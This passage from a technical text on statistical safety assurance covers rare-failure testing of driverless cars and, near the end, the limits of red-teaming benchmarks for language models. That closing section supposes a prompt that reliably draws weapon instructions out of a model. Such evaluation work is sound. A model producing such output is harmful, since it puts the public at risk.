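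All these methods rely on the score falling as the search approaches a failure. If the detector reports everyone at 20 metres except people in long rain capes, the score stays at 7 until the search happens to try a cape. Earlier scores give the optimiser no trend to follow, so it has little advantage over random testing.

### A search for missed pedestrians

In *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a simulated car with a learned camera detector. They explain that no algorithm can decide in general whether every run of such a system satisfies its requirement, so they looked for counterexamples. In one scenario, a pedestrian crosses the road in front of a parked car. The team varied the speeds, the parked car's model and colour, and the colours of the pedestrian's clothes.

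The first 195 tests were preset so that every combination of values for any three of the most important variables, and for any two of the others, occurred at least once. In 67 of them, the car broke the rule against collisions. Simulated annealing then started from passing tests with low scores and found 5 more violations in up to 300 further runs. The detector's errors depended on combinations of features. For example, when a pedestrian in white trousers was next to one model of white car, the detector missed only the car, but with another white model it missed only the pedestrian.

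The 67 failures are 34 percent of the preset tests, but this is not an estimate of p, because the tests covered combinations without regard to how common they are and the team deliberately made the scenario hard. At the highest speed, 30 metres per second, the car was 42 metres away when the pedestrian was directly in front of it, and stopping from that speed takes 56 metres even with hard braking at 8 metres per second squared. Some of the collisions may therefore not have been caused by the detector.

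A search can also steer other road users straight into the car, so Tuncali and colleagues added a requirement that no collision follow shortly after a perception error. The preset tests produced 67 violations of this requirement, and the search produced another 12.

### Adaptive stress testing

Simulated annealing lowers the score no matter how improbable the encounter becomes. Adaptive stress testing instead searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that leads to a failure (Moss, Gupta and colleagues, 2021, *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment*). It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. At each time step the program chooses a disturbance, such as an error in the perceived position of another vehicle. Its reward is the logarithm of that disturbance's probability, so adding the rewards is equivalent to multiplying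 the probabilities. A run that ends without a collision receives a large penalty, which grows with the smallest distance between the vehicles.

The reward is higher for more plausible failures. If position errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 metre, five successive errors of 1 metre are about 22,000 times as likely as one error of 5 metres and four of zero. If both sequences cause a collision, the program receives a higher reward for the five small errors.

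In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), from Stanford and the trucking company Torc Robotics, applied the method to a commercial driving system for trucks, in a scenario where another vehicle cuts in ahead. They compared the method with plain simulation and with diffusion-based failure sampling, which trains a generative model on the most dangerous runs so far and then draws new runs from it.

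| Method | Runs in the final evaluation | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 2,000 | 0 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 9 |

Adaptive stress testing and the diffusion model each first used 1,000 training runs. Without these two methods, the engineers would have had no failures to study. But adaptive stress testing kept producing variants of one pattern, while the diffusion model found more varied and more probable failures. Four of the diffusion model's nine collisions were physically unavoidable, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the driving system.

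Plain simulation found no failures to repair, but it is the only one of the three that directly bounds the collision probability. By the rule of three, 2,000 runs without a collision put that probability below 0.15 percent with 95 percent confidence, for this scenario and the simulated sensor noise. The 94.6 percent figure reflects how well the program had learned to cause collisions.

### What a search shows about p

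Finding a failure does not show how common failures are. Knowing the probability of the most likely failing sequence is not enough either, because the failure probability p is the total probability of all failing sequences, and the search has found only a few of them.

An unsuccessful search gives no upper bound on p unless someone knows how likely it was to find a failure. Shi and colleagues ran two search tools on eight learned controllers, all of which could fail. For three of the controllers (a pendulum, a lane-keeping car and a line of eight cars), an established tool that had won a prize in 2022 found no violation in 50 complete searches, and repeating the experiment ten times did not help. The team's own tool found a violation in every search. It fits a simple program that imitates the neural network, searches that program, which takes less computation to run, and then checks the result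 on the real controller.

By the rule of three, the established tool's 500 unsuccessful searches put an upper limit of about 0.6 percent on its chance of finding a failure in each search. They do not limit the lane-keeping car's chance of failure, though an engineer who had only this tool might well have concluded that the car was safe.

Planted flaws can show how often a search succeeds, as well as how many misses reviewers notice. But the result holds only for flaws like the planted ones, and people tend to plant flaws they have already thought of.

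### Importance sampling

Importance sampling turns a targeted search into an estimate of p. The tester draws encounters from a proposal distribution Q, in which dangerous situations are more common than in the operational profile P, and then corrects for the difference. Each encounter x gets the weight

w(x) = P(x) / Q(x),

and with e(x) = 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, the estimate from N runs is

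estimated p = (1/N) · Σ w(x_i) · e(x_i), summed over the runs i.

The estimate is right on average because Q cancels: Σ Q(x) · (P(x)/Q(x)) · e(x) = Σ P(x) · e(x) = p. This holds only if Q gives nonzero probability to every encounter in which the system can fail.

Suppose rainy nights make up 1 percent of encounters and the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 50 on those nights. A random sample of 2,000 encounters would contain about 20 rainy nights and probably no miss among them. If the tester instead makes half of the 2,000 runs rainy nights, each rainy night has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each ordinary encounter has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. With 20 misses on rainy nights and none elsewhere, the estimate is 20 × 0.02 / 2,000 = 0.0002, below the limit of 0.001. One miss in an ordinary encounter would add 0.00099 and raise the estimate above the limit.

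A poor proposal can hide failures altogether. Suppose the tester makes 99 percent of the runs rainy nights, and the detector also misses 1 pedestrian in 500 in ordinary conditions. The true p is then about 0.0022, more than twice the limit. But only 20 of the 2,000 runs are ordinary encounters, and there is a 96 percent chance that the detector misses no pedestrians in them. In that case the tester sees about 40 misses, all on rainy nights, and estimates p as 0.0002 with a relative error of only 16 percent. In the other 4 percent of cases, an ordinary miss with a weight of 99 pushes the estimate to about 0.05. The estimates average out to the true p over many campaigns, even though almost every one of them is badly wrong.

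*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), a paper on harmful outputs of language models, calls this problem under-coverage. It warns that the estimator can collapse even when the proposal produces many failures. The danger is greatest when failures have several unrelated causes. Adaptive methods move the proposal step by step towards the failures, but *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that their estimates become less stable when the failures lie in separate regions.

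Testers can protect themselves by mixing targeted and ordinary encounters. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, draw a share α of the runs from the targeted distribution and the rest from the operational profile. No weight can then exceed W = 1/(1 − α), which is 2 if α is one half. With this cap they prove that, with confidence 1 − β,

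p ≤ Z + √(2V · ln(2/β) / N) + 7W · ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)),

where Z is the weighted estimate and V is the variance of the weighted results.

Protecting against large weights increases the number of runs needed when no failures are found. Z and V are then both zero, but the last term remains. At 95 percent confidence and α = 0.5, reducing that term to 0.001 takes about 17,200 runs, whereas a plain random test needs 2,995. The tester would do better to ignore the targeted half of the runs and apply the rule of three to the ordinary half, which takes 5,990 runs in total.

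The bound does better when failures occur and the proposal is good. In a simulation of a car braking behind another, with a true failure probability of 0.00845, Dietrich and colleagues found that the gap between their bound and the true value shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, compared with 1/√N for the plain binomial bound. The gain was smaller for a simulated drone. After a million runs, their bound was 0.0138 and the binomial bound was 0.0143, while the true value was about 0.0137. Both systems failed in around 1 percent of cases, so the experiments do not show how the bound performs for the much rarer failures that safety limits usually address.

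### Multilevel splitting

Instead of guessing where failures lie, a tester can approach them in stages. Multilevel splitting, which reliability engineers know as subset simulation, replaces one very rare event with a chain of fairly common ones. For the braking car, the levels are successively smaller scores:

1. Simulate 1,000 random encounters and record the score of each.
2. Set the first level so that a tenth of the runs fall below it, say at a score of 6.
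3. Discard the other runs. Copy the 100 that remain and alter the copies at random, in a way that keeps them representative of all encounters with scores below 6.
4. Set the next level so that a tenth of these new runs fall below it, and repeat until the level reaches zero.
5. Multiply the fractions.

If the probability of a negative score is 1 in a million, the chain has six levels with a fraction of 1 in 10 each, since 0.1^6 = 0.000001. With 1,000 runs per level, the procedure takes about 6,000 runs. The squared relative error of each fraction is (1 − 0.1) / (0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. If the levels are independent, the six squared errors add up to 0.054, and the relative error of the product is √0.054, or about 23 percent.

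Plain simulation needs about 100 million runs to estimate the same probability with a relative error of 10 percent, while splitting needs about 32,400. For a relative error of 23 percent, plain simulation needs 18.5 million runs, roughly 3,000 times as many as splitting.

These figures are optimistic because the copies start out identical. If each copy needs ten alterations to become different enough, the 6,000 runs become 51,000, and the runs will probably still share some similarity. Splitting also depends on the score leading to every kind of failure. Suppose the detector overlooks people in rain capes in good light. Those encounters are likely to disappear at the first level, because no similar encounters have low scores. The final product would then omit these failures with no sign of an error. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025)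 combines splitting with importance sampling for systems whose failures lie in several separate regions.

### Neural bridge sampling

Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues proposed a smoother version of splitting in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020). Their method keeps runs above a level but gives them less weight at each successive stage. The estimate is again a product of ratios between successive stages, and is accurate only if neighbouring stages overlap. To increase the overlap, the method trains a neural network that maps every stage to a similar shape. It also uses the slope of the score to move runs towards failure, so the simulator must supply this slope or an approximation of it.

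The team gave each method the same budget of 50,000 to 100,000 simulator runs and repeated every experiment ten times. The relative errors below are the square roots of the published mean-square errors.

| System | True failure probability | Plain simulation | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller driving a car up a hill | 1.6 in 100,000 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
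| Rocket landing in gusts of wind | 2.3 in 100,000 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Learned racing driver A | about 2.5 in 100,000 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Learned racing driver B | about 1 in 100,000 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

Splitting worked very well for the rocket, but it was little better than plain simulation for the racing drivers and worse than plain simulation for the hill. Sinha and colleagues attribute this last result to the irregular shape of the failure region. The ideal error of 23 percent from 6,000 runs is therefore a poor guide to splitting's error on learned systems, even with ten times as many runs. Neural bridge sampling had the smallest error in every case, but an error of 48 percent still leaves p uncertain by a factor of two or more.

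The racing drivers also show why an estimate can be more useful than a list of failures. Their average scores were almost equal, at 903 and 899 points, and a search could have found crashes for both. Only the estimates showed that driver A failed disastrously more than twice as often as driver B. A mathematical proof guarantees that the hill controller succeeds from any starting position in a given range if the car starts at rest. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random starting speed, which the proof doesn't cover, and the controller sometimes failed.

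In 2026, Warner and colleagues applied the search to a commercial driving system but did not estimate its collision probability. That same year, Dietrich and colleagues added a guarantee that holds for any finite number of runs, which a point estimate lacks, but demonstrated it on simplified vehicle models.

### The simulator's own error

Every estimate in this section applies to the simulator. More runs reduce the statistical error but not the difference between simulated and real encounters. Sinha and colleagues assume that the distribution of encounters is known, and warn that a wrong distribution could lead to overconfidence. Warner and colleagues write that they did not explore the gap between simulation and reality. They set the sensor noise at a level that a real sensor should not exceed, rather than measuring it.

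Estimates of rare failure probabilities are particularly sensitive to such choices. If a collision requires a position error of at least five standard deviations in one direction, and errors follow a normal distribution, its probability is about 1 in 3.5 million. If the real sensor's standard deviation is 10 percent larger than the simulated one, the probability rises to about 1 in 365,000. An estimate from the simulation could therefore be wrong by nearly a factor of ten, even if its statistical error is only 10 percent.

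Engineers therefore have to test the simulator separately. One way is to record real encounters, recreate each one in the simulator, and count the cases in which the real detector misses a pedestrian whom the simulated one reports. The real failure probability can exceed the simulated one by at most the probability of such a case:

p(real) ≤ p(simulated) + P(real miss and simulated pass).

If the simulated p is 0.0002, the last term must be no more than 0.0008 for the detector to meet its limit. Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes 3,744 random real encounters with no such case. But 2,995 real encounters without a miss would have shown directly, with the same confidence, that the detector meets its limit, so a simulator checked this way saves no real tests.

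Comparing distances uses more of the information in each real encounter. If the real detector reports pedestrians 0.5 metres later than the simulated one on average, and the difference rarely exceeds 2 metres, engineers can require 2 metres of extra margin in every simulated run. A few hundred encounters may be enough to measure the typical difference but are too few to show how often much larger differences occur, so engineers must make assumptions about the largest ones.

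*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article by the Norwegian certification company DNV about the work of Dietrich and colleagues, accepts that the bound depends on the simulator and the assumed operating conditions. It argues that such evidence is still valuable if the assumptions are explicit, because others can then examine and challenge them. This is a fair defence, and a bound with stated assumptions is better than a report that a search found nothing, but it leaves the most difficult assumption for someone else to check.

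## Adding prior knowledge to test results

A test of the "unsafe" null counts only test results. A pedestrian detector that a careful team has checked in a simulator for two years needs the same 2,995 clean encounters as one that a student trained over a weekend. Engineers usually have other evidence about a system before its first road test. Strigini remarks that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions that give some confidence in its safety.

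*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) reports that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation asks for two "legs" of evidence. One is evidence that the developer worked to a high standard, and the other is a set of independent checks, including statistical testing.

Bayesian inference can combine earlier evidence and test results in one figure. The assessor expresses the earlier evidence as a prior, which spreads probability over all possible values of the failure probability p, and updates it with the test results to obtain a posterior. *CUBICS* (2026) does this for learned components, with a separate failure probability for each driving situation. The prior is difficult to specify because two years of simulation may justify saying that the detector is probably very good, but they do not establish how probable p = 0.0003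 is compared with p = 0.003.

### What a convenient prior assumes

Assessors often fill this gap with a standard prior that looks neutral. The table applies four such priors to the pedestrian detector, none based on evidence about it.

| Prior | Probability that p ≤ 0.001 before testing | Clean encounters for a 95 percent posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform: all values from 0 to 1 equally probable | 0.1% | 2,994 |
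| Jeffreys prior, a standard "uninformative" curve | 2% | about 1,920 |
| All powers of ten equally probable, from 1 in a million to 1 | 50% | about 770 |
| All powers of ten equally probable, from 1 in a billion to 1 | 67% | about 400 |

The uniform prior happens to give almost the classical answer, even though it assumes a 50% chance that the detector misses more than half of all pedestrians. The Jeffreys prior requires over 1,000 fewer encounters. Moving the lower end of the range of assumed miss rates from one in a million to one in a billion nearly halves the number of encounters required, without any new evidence about the detector. If the range began at 10^−60, the detector would pass without any testing.

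The data soon outweigh the prior when a system fails often, but not when testing produces no failures. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the conclusion then depends heavily on assumptions the assessor added only to complete the prior distribution.

### The least favourable prior

Strigini, Bishop, Povyakalo, Zhao and their colleagues have developed an alternative called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as "I am 90 percent confident that this detector misses at most 1 pedestrian in 10,000". Infinitely many priors are consistent with that belief, and the method finds the one that gives the lowest posterior confidence.

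Let θ be the assessor's confidence that p is at most ε, where ε is a target stricter than the limit p0. After n encounters without a miss, the derivation runs as follows:

1. The probability of a clean run, (1 − p)^n, falls as p rises.
2. The posterior confidence that p ≤ p0 is G / (G + B). G is the prior probability of each acceptable value of p multiplied by (1 − p)^n and added up, and B is the same sum for the unacceptable values.
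3. To make G small, place the whole of θ at ε, the value within the stated belief that explains a clean run least well. G is then θ(1 − ε)^n.
4. To make B large, place the remaining 1 − θ just above p0, since of all unacceptable detectors this one is the most likely to survive the test. B is then (1 − θ)(1 − p0)^n.

The lowest posterior confidence is therefore

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p0)^n].

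For the pedestrian detector, take ε = 0.0001 and p0 = 0.001.

| Prior belief θ | Clean encounters for 95 percent posterior confidence | Posterior confidence after 2,995 clean encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 | 62% |
| 50% | 3,270 | 94% |
| 80% | 1,731 | 98% |
| 90% | 830 | 99% |
| 95% | 0 | over 99% |

An assessor who strongly believes that the system meets the target needs nearly three quarters fewer encounters than the 2,995 required by the classical test. An assessor who thinks the system is equally likely to meet or miss the target needs more than 2,995. The two methods require the same number when θ, the prior probability that the system meets the target, is about 56 percent.

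The third prior in the earlier table gives the detector a one in three chance of meeting the target of 1 in 10,000. If the assessor keeps that belief but drops the rest of the curve, the number of clean encounters required rises from about 770 to 4,040. The difference comes entirely from how each prior distributes the probability that the detector fails to meet the target. The convenient curve spreads much of that probability over detectors that miss 1 pedestrian in 100 or 1 in 10, which a short test exposes, while the least favourable prior concentrates it on detectors barely worse than the target.

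The drawback of this caution is that the method gives no confidence in any limit stricter than ε, however long the detector runs without a miss. Even after a million encounters without one, the method would not support the claim that the detector misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 20,000. Bishop and colleagues call such a prediction neither useful nor credible, and say that the assessor would by then need further evidence to justify a stricter target.

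### Two meanings of 95 percent

In a classical test at 95 percent confidence, a detector whose error rate is at or above the limit would pass at most 5 percent of the time. A posterior of 95 percent means something different, that this particular detector has a 95 percent probability of meeting the limit, given the test run and what the assessor believed beforehand.

Classical confidence and the assessor's belief after testing can each be high when the other is low. After 2,995 clean encounters the classical confidence is 95 percent, but an assessor who began with a 10 percent belief that the detector is acceptable may be only 62 percent sure of it. After 830 clean encounters, an assessor who began at 90 percent is 95 percent sure, though a detector exactly at the limit would pass that test 44 percent of the time. The shorter test protects the public only if bad detectors rarely reach it,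 which the assessor assumes by setting θ at 90 percent.

### Results for driverless cars

Zhao and colleagues compare their formula with RAND's calculation that a car must drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is as safe as American drivers. In their example, the manufacturer aims for a car 100 times safer than those drivers. If an assessor starts out 90 percent sure that the car meets this goal, 69 million miles without a death are enough for a 95 percent posterior belief that it is at least as safe as the drivers. An assessor who starts out 10 percent sure needs 476 million. If the car is updated after 69 million miles, even an assessor who is 99 percent sure that the new version is no worse needs about 19 million more.

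The results change when the test record includes deaths. For a record with 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues calculate how many miles are needed to support the claim that the car is 20 percent safer than human drivers. They find that it takes 6.4 billion miles with a uniform prior and 79 billion with the least favourable prior, with θ at 90 percent.

Much of that gap comes from an extra assumption. Once a failure has occurred, the most reliable detectors are the least likely to have produced the record, so the least favourable prior moves θ from ε down to the lowest failure probability that the assessor considers possible. For the driverless car, Zhao and colleagues set this floor at one death in 10^15 miles. In the pedestrian example, with θ at 90 percent and a floor of 1 in a million, a single miss raises the requirement from 830 encounters to about 7,660. With a floor of 1 in 100 million,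 it rises to about 12,300. The classical plan that allows one miss needs 4,742. An assessor who admits that the detector might be closer to perfect has to test it for longer, which is hard to defend as a safety measure, so the method is most convincing when testing produces no failures.

### Cautious assumptions that turn optimistic

Zhao and colleagues show that an assessor who uses the same pessimistic prior for every question can become overconfident, because the least favourable prior depends on the question.

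Suppose an assessor with θ at 90 percent uses the prior that makes the detector's expected failure probability as high as possible. For ten clean encounters, that prior places the remaining 10 percent on a detector that misses about 1 pedestrian in 11, which raises the average. If the assessor uses the same prior to find the probability that p is below 0.001, the result is 96 percent, and the detector passes. But ten clean encounters count heavily only against a detector as bad as that one. They are almost no evidence against a detector that misses 1 in 900, so the correct least favourable prior for this question gives just 90 percent, the belief that the assessor started with.

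Salako and Muhammad find a related problem in many logs, which record that a classifier failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. Even when assessors try to use these logs conservatively, the resulting claims can be dangerously optimistic.

### Why fewer takeovers do not show safety

Companies that test self-driving cars on public roads with a human driver at the wheel report disengagements, the occasions when control passes from the car to the driver. Disengagements are far more common than serious crashes and have become rarer over the years. Zhao and colleagues used 51 months of Waymo's figures to forecast safety from this trend. They found the forecasts useful for planning further tests but rejected them as grounds for deciding that a car is safe enough.

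A disengagement depends on the driver as well as the car. Nervous drivers take over when nothing is wrong, and some dangerous moments pass without anyone noticing. Drivers may also pay less attention as the car improves. Suppose a car makes 10 dangerous errors in 10,000 miles and its driver corrects 9. A later version makes 2 errors in the same distance, but the driver has come to trust it and corrects only 45 percent of them. Disengagements fall tenfold, from 9 to 0.9, while errors fall only fivefold and uncorrected errors rise slightly, from 1 to 1.1. A company can also lower its disengagement count by telling drivers to intervene less.

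Even if every disengagement is genuine, the trend, like old mileage, cannot rule out a bad update, and the forecast would stay favourable until new failures arrived. Zhao and colleagues would accept a forecast as a source of prior belief if someone had cleaned the data and shown that earlier predictions made with, say, 99 percent confidence had been right 99 percent of the time. They note that researchers have rarely checked forecasts at such high confidence levels.

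### Where the prior belief comes from

Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the earlier systems that passed similar checks and finding the fraction that turned out to meet their targets after long use. The assessor then lowers this fraction somewhat, because the new system may differ from the old ones, and raises it if the system does well in simulation. They expect the strongest beliefs to rest on simple safety monitors, which engineers can verify by conventional methods.

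For a learned detector, such a history takes a lot of testing to establish. Suppose that a company has built ten detectors by the same process and nine met the target of 1 miss in 10,000. This suggests a θ of 90 percent, but with only ten cases the 95 percent lower bound is about 61 percent. A cautious assessor who used this bound would need about 2,790 clean encounters, hardly fewer than the classical test requires. Showing that the nine earlier detectors met the target would also have taken about 30,000 clean encounters for each, at 95 percent confidence.

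Confidence in careful development has proved wrong before. Bishop and colleagues recall that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Both projects were expensive and extensively checked.

The person who sets θ can therefore decide the outcome. A manufacturer that sets θ at 95 percent needs no road tests, and raising θ from 80 to 90 percent reduces the number of encounters required by about 900. In *How safe is safe enough for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman (2023) calls the governance of deployment the foremost ethical issue and asks who decides what is safe enough, and on what data. In testimony to the US Congress the same year, Koopman (2023) called for independent assessment as well as regulatory oversight. An independent assessor would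 help, though two honest assessors may still disagree about θ. They could avoid some of this disagreement by publishing the minimum prior belief needed for a result to reach a given posterior. For example, a clean run of 2,995 encounters gives a posterior of at least 95 percent to everyone who began with 56 percent or more.

### Arguments from probable perfection

Some systems are so simple that engineers may reasonably believe they contain no dangerous fault at all. Bishop and colleagues write P for the prior probability that the failure probability is exactly zero. If it is zero, the system never fails, however long it runs. If it is not, let q be its failure probability. After T clean demands, the chance of another F without a mishap is then

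[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(T + F)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^T].

The method takes whichever q makes this fraction smallest. A very unreliable system would probably have failed already, and a nearly perfect one will probably not fail soon, so the least favourable q lies in between. The result depends only on P and on the ratio of future to past operation, which Bishop and colleagues call k. If P is 82 percent, a clean record of any length supports 95 percent confidence that the system will run for the same length of time again without a mishap. For the same confidence over a period five times as long as the past record, P must be 92 percent. For a period 100 times as long, P must be about 95 percent, so the clean record adds practically nothing.

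They consider a high P plausible for the safety monitor of a vehicle in a mine or factory, where the surroundings are simple, but they don't expect it for a car on public roads. A learned pedestrian detector is also unlikely to have a high P. For such systems, they replace perfection with a failure probability too small to matter over the period in question. This substitution works only for short periods.

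The claim is also more modest than a limit on p. It concerns whether a certain fleet will get through a certain amount of driving, and a company can use that to decide how fast the fleet may grow. In one of their examples, the developer is 80 percent confident that the car causes at most one accident in 100 million kilometres, and wants 90 percent confidence in no accident during the next stage. This gives k = 3:

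1. One car drives for a month without an accident. The record of one car-month supports three more, so three cars may drive for the next month.
2. The record is now four car-months and supports twelve. Nine cars may drive for a month.
3. The record reaches 13 car-months and supports 39, which is about 4.3 months for the nine cars.

Bishop and colleagues call this future period the confidence horizon. It gets shorter in calendar time when the fleet grows, because more cars use it up faster. With k = 5 and a fleet of constant size, one clean year supports the next five. If cars join the fleet at a steady rate, one clean year supports only the next √(5 + 1) − 1, or about 1.45, years.

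The reasoning holds only if neither the car nor its use changes in a way that makes the car less safe. It also stops applying after a single accident, which shows that the car is not perfect. An acceptable car will eventually have an accident. One with exactly the failure probability that the requirement allows has about a 10 percent chance of an accident in the first tenth of the distance over which one is expected. Bishop and colleagues therefore recommend the method for a road car only in the early phase of its release.

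### The dispute over phased deployment

In *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*, Brad Templeton, a writer on self-driving cars, argues that society should ask whether a car is unlikely to be much worse than human drivers, rather than demand proof of safety before release. This is easier to show than that the car is slightly better. The difference, he writes, is "where you give the benefit of the doubt". New drivers get a licence after a very basic test, on the presumption that they will drive about as well as other teenagers, and lose it only after a bad record. Under his proposal, a company would likewise test its cars on tracks, in simulation and with safety drivers, then release them and monitor them carefully. If incidents exceeded the safety goal, the company would limit where the cars drive or bring back the safety drivers until it had fixed the problem.

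The comparison with teenage drivers relies on a very good prior. Millions of teenagers have already driven, so a licensing authority knows roughly what to expect of the next one. Nobody has such a record for a new type of driverless car, and a flaw in its software is present in every car in the fleet.

Withdrawal also works better for some dangers than for others. Frequent minor crashes would reveal a clumsy car quickly. But suppose a car drives smoothly and has ten times the human death rate. Its first fatal crash would come after about 9 million miles on average. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have about a 10 percent chance of a death within that distance, so this death alone would not refute the "safe" null at the 5 percent level. If the company considered only the mileage record, it could keep driving until somebody else died, though an investigation of the first crash might well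 give it a reason to stop.

In *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, Templeton says that road tests endanger the public and asks how much danger is tolerable. In *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*, he argues for accepting some danger because delaying the start by a year delays the whole later reduction in deaths by roughly a year. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* presents a scenario in which early autonomous cars improve until they are about 90 percent safer than human drivers, and save an estimated 1.1 million American lives by 2070.

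Such estimates assume an improvement that the early cars have not yet shown. They also weigh deaths on the road today against lives saved later. Strigini lists the ethics of transferring risk between future and current users as an open question. In slides for San Francisco's transportation authority, Koopman (2023) rejects the claim that a future reduction in risk justifies taking chances now, and recommends a policy of "do no harm".

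Koopman's technical objection is that driving a car without a human at the wheel to find out whether it is safe exposes the public to the risk being tested. The abstract of his talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022) extends the objection to arguments from probable perfection and to the phased release of updates.

The three-stage example above shows how strong the objection is. Before the first month there is no record, so the only protection is the prior belief of 80 percent. Under the least favourable prior, the risk of an accident in that month could be as high as 20 percent, twice what the developer accepts for later stages. The later stages don't show that the car is safe either. Suppose it causes ten times as many accidents as the developer believes, one in 10 million kilometres. If each car drives 10,000 kilometres a month, as in the example, the fleet has a 99 percent chance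 of completing its 13 car-months without an accident and a 96 percent chance of completing the next 39. The promise of 90 percent holds comfortably because nine cars do not drive very far, but a pedestrian who meets one of them still faces ten times the intended risk.

Bishop and colleagues agree that the confidence to begin must come from evidence gathered beforehand. Their method limits the number of accidents that a company risks while it learns. This suits a regulator worried about total harm, but not one who holds that each road user is entitled to a car at least as safe as a human driver, because a small fleet of unsafe cars can meet its limit. Waymo's later record shows that a phased release can end well, but we cannot infer from one success how risky the first driverless miles were.

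Koopman proposes basing each expansion of deployment on whether the safety case has held up, instead of on the miles driven. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment*, had already proposed basing the deployment decision on a combination of testing, engineering rigour, feedback from operation and a transparent safety culture. For the pedestrian detector, a company might have to show before each expansion that the assumptions in its safety case had held so far, for instance that night encounters were no more common than it had assumed and that the detector had reported people in rain capes in time. A failed assumption would then stop the expansion even if nobody had been hurt. Such failures are much more common than deaths, so they give an earlier warning than a count of accidents, provided that someone other than the manufacturer judges whether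 an assumption has failed.

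## Testing language models for rare or dangerous behaviour

A general language model has no operational profile comparable to that of a pedestrian detector, which does one job on roads where engineers can observe the traffic. People use a language model for anything they can put into words, and they change their requests as they learn what it can do. Some deliberately look for prompts that produce harm, so a test result depends on how hard the testers tried to find such prompts, and a determined user may try harder.

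People also use these models so heavily that even very rare behaviour occurs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions every day. If a model gives a harmful answer to 1 query in 100 million and receives a billion queries a day, it will give about ten harmful answers a day. A test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly find none.

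### Two different claims

Developers make two kinds of safety claim about a model. One is that it does harm in at most a proportion p0 of uses, which concerns its average behaviour, and the other is that it cannot do X, which concerns the most that anyone could get it to do. Evidence for one claim may have little bearing on the other.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query x produces the behaviour its elicitation probability, written q(x) here. It takes the place of the detector's e(x), which could only be 0 or 1:

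p = Σ Pr(x) · q(x), summed over all queries x.

The first claim is that p, the proportion of queries that produce dangerous behaviour, is at most a threshold p0. The second is that q(x), the probability that prompt x produces it, stays negligible for every prompt, even if the user adds tools or trains the model further. Suppose one prompt always produces instructions for a weapon, and only 1 in 10 million queries contains it. Then p is 1 in 10 million, but anyone who knows the prompt can get the instructions every time.

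### Which harm rates a benchmark can certify

Kaur calculated what eight public test suites could show about the first claim. Most are lists of prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. Kaur used only the number of prompts and treated the prompts as independent. The table shows five of the suites.

| Suite | Prompts | Harm rate that a clean result rules out (95 percent) | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
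|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1 in 84 | 78% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 1 in 105 | 73% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 1 in 134 | 67% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 1 in 174 | 59% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 1 in 701 | 12% |

Seven of the eight suites are large enough to support a limit of 1 in 100, and none is large enough for 1 in 1,000. However, a perfect score on XSTest or SafetyBench would not bound how often a model produces harm, whatever the suite's size. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that check for needless refusals, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

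Comparing two models takes more prompts than bounding the harm rate of one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a new model's harm rate is half the old model's rate of 1 in 100, a developer needs about 3,680 prompts for each model. AdvBench gives a 23 percent chance of detecting this difference, and even the largest suite gives only 59 percent. A report that two models do not differ significantly on AdvBench is therefore weak evidence that they are equally safe.

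Benchmark writers also produce many prompts from a few templates. If AdvBench had 25 prompts per template, and results from the same template had a correlation of 0.1, its 520 prompts would provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. A test with no failures would then rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 50.

Developers do not always make clear what they counted. In one of Kaur's examples, Anthropic reported that its model Claude 2 gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal in 4 of 328 cases. That is 1.2 percent of prompts, with a 95 percent interval from 0.33 to 3.09 percent. But the company had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, so the rate per response was between 0.24 and 1.2 percent. This is the rate that matters to users, and the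 published figures leave it uncertain by a factor of five.

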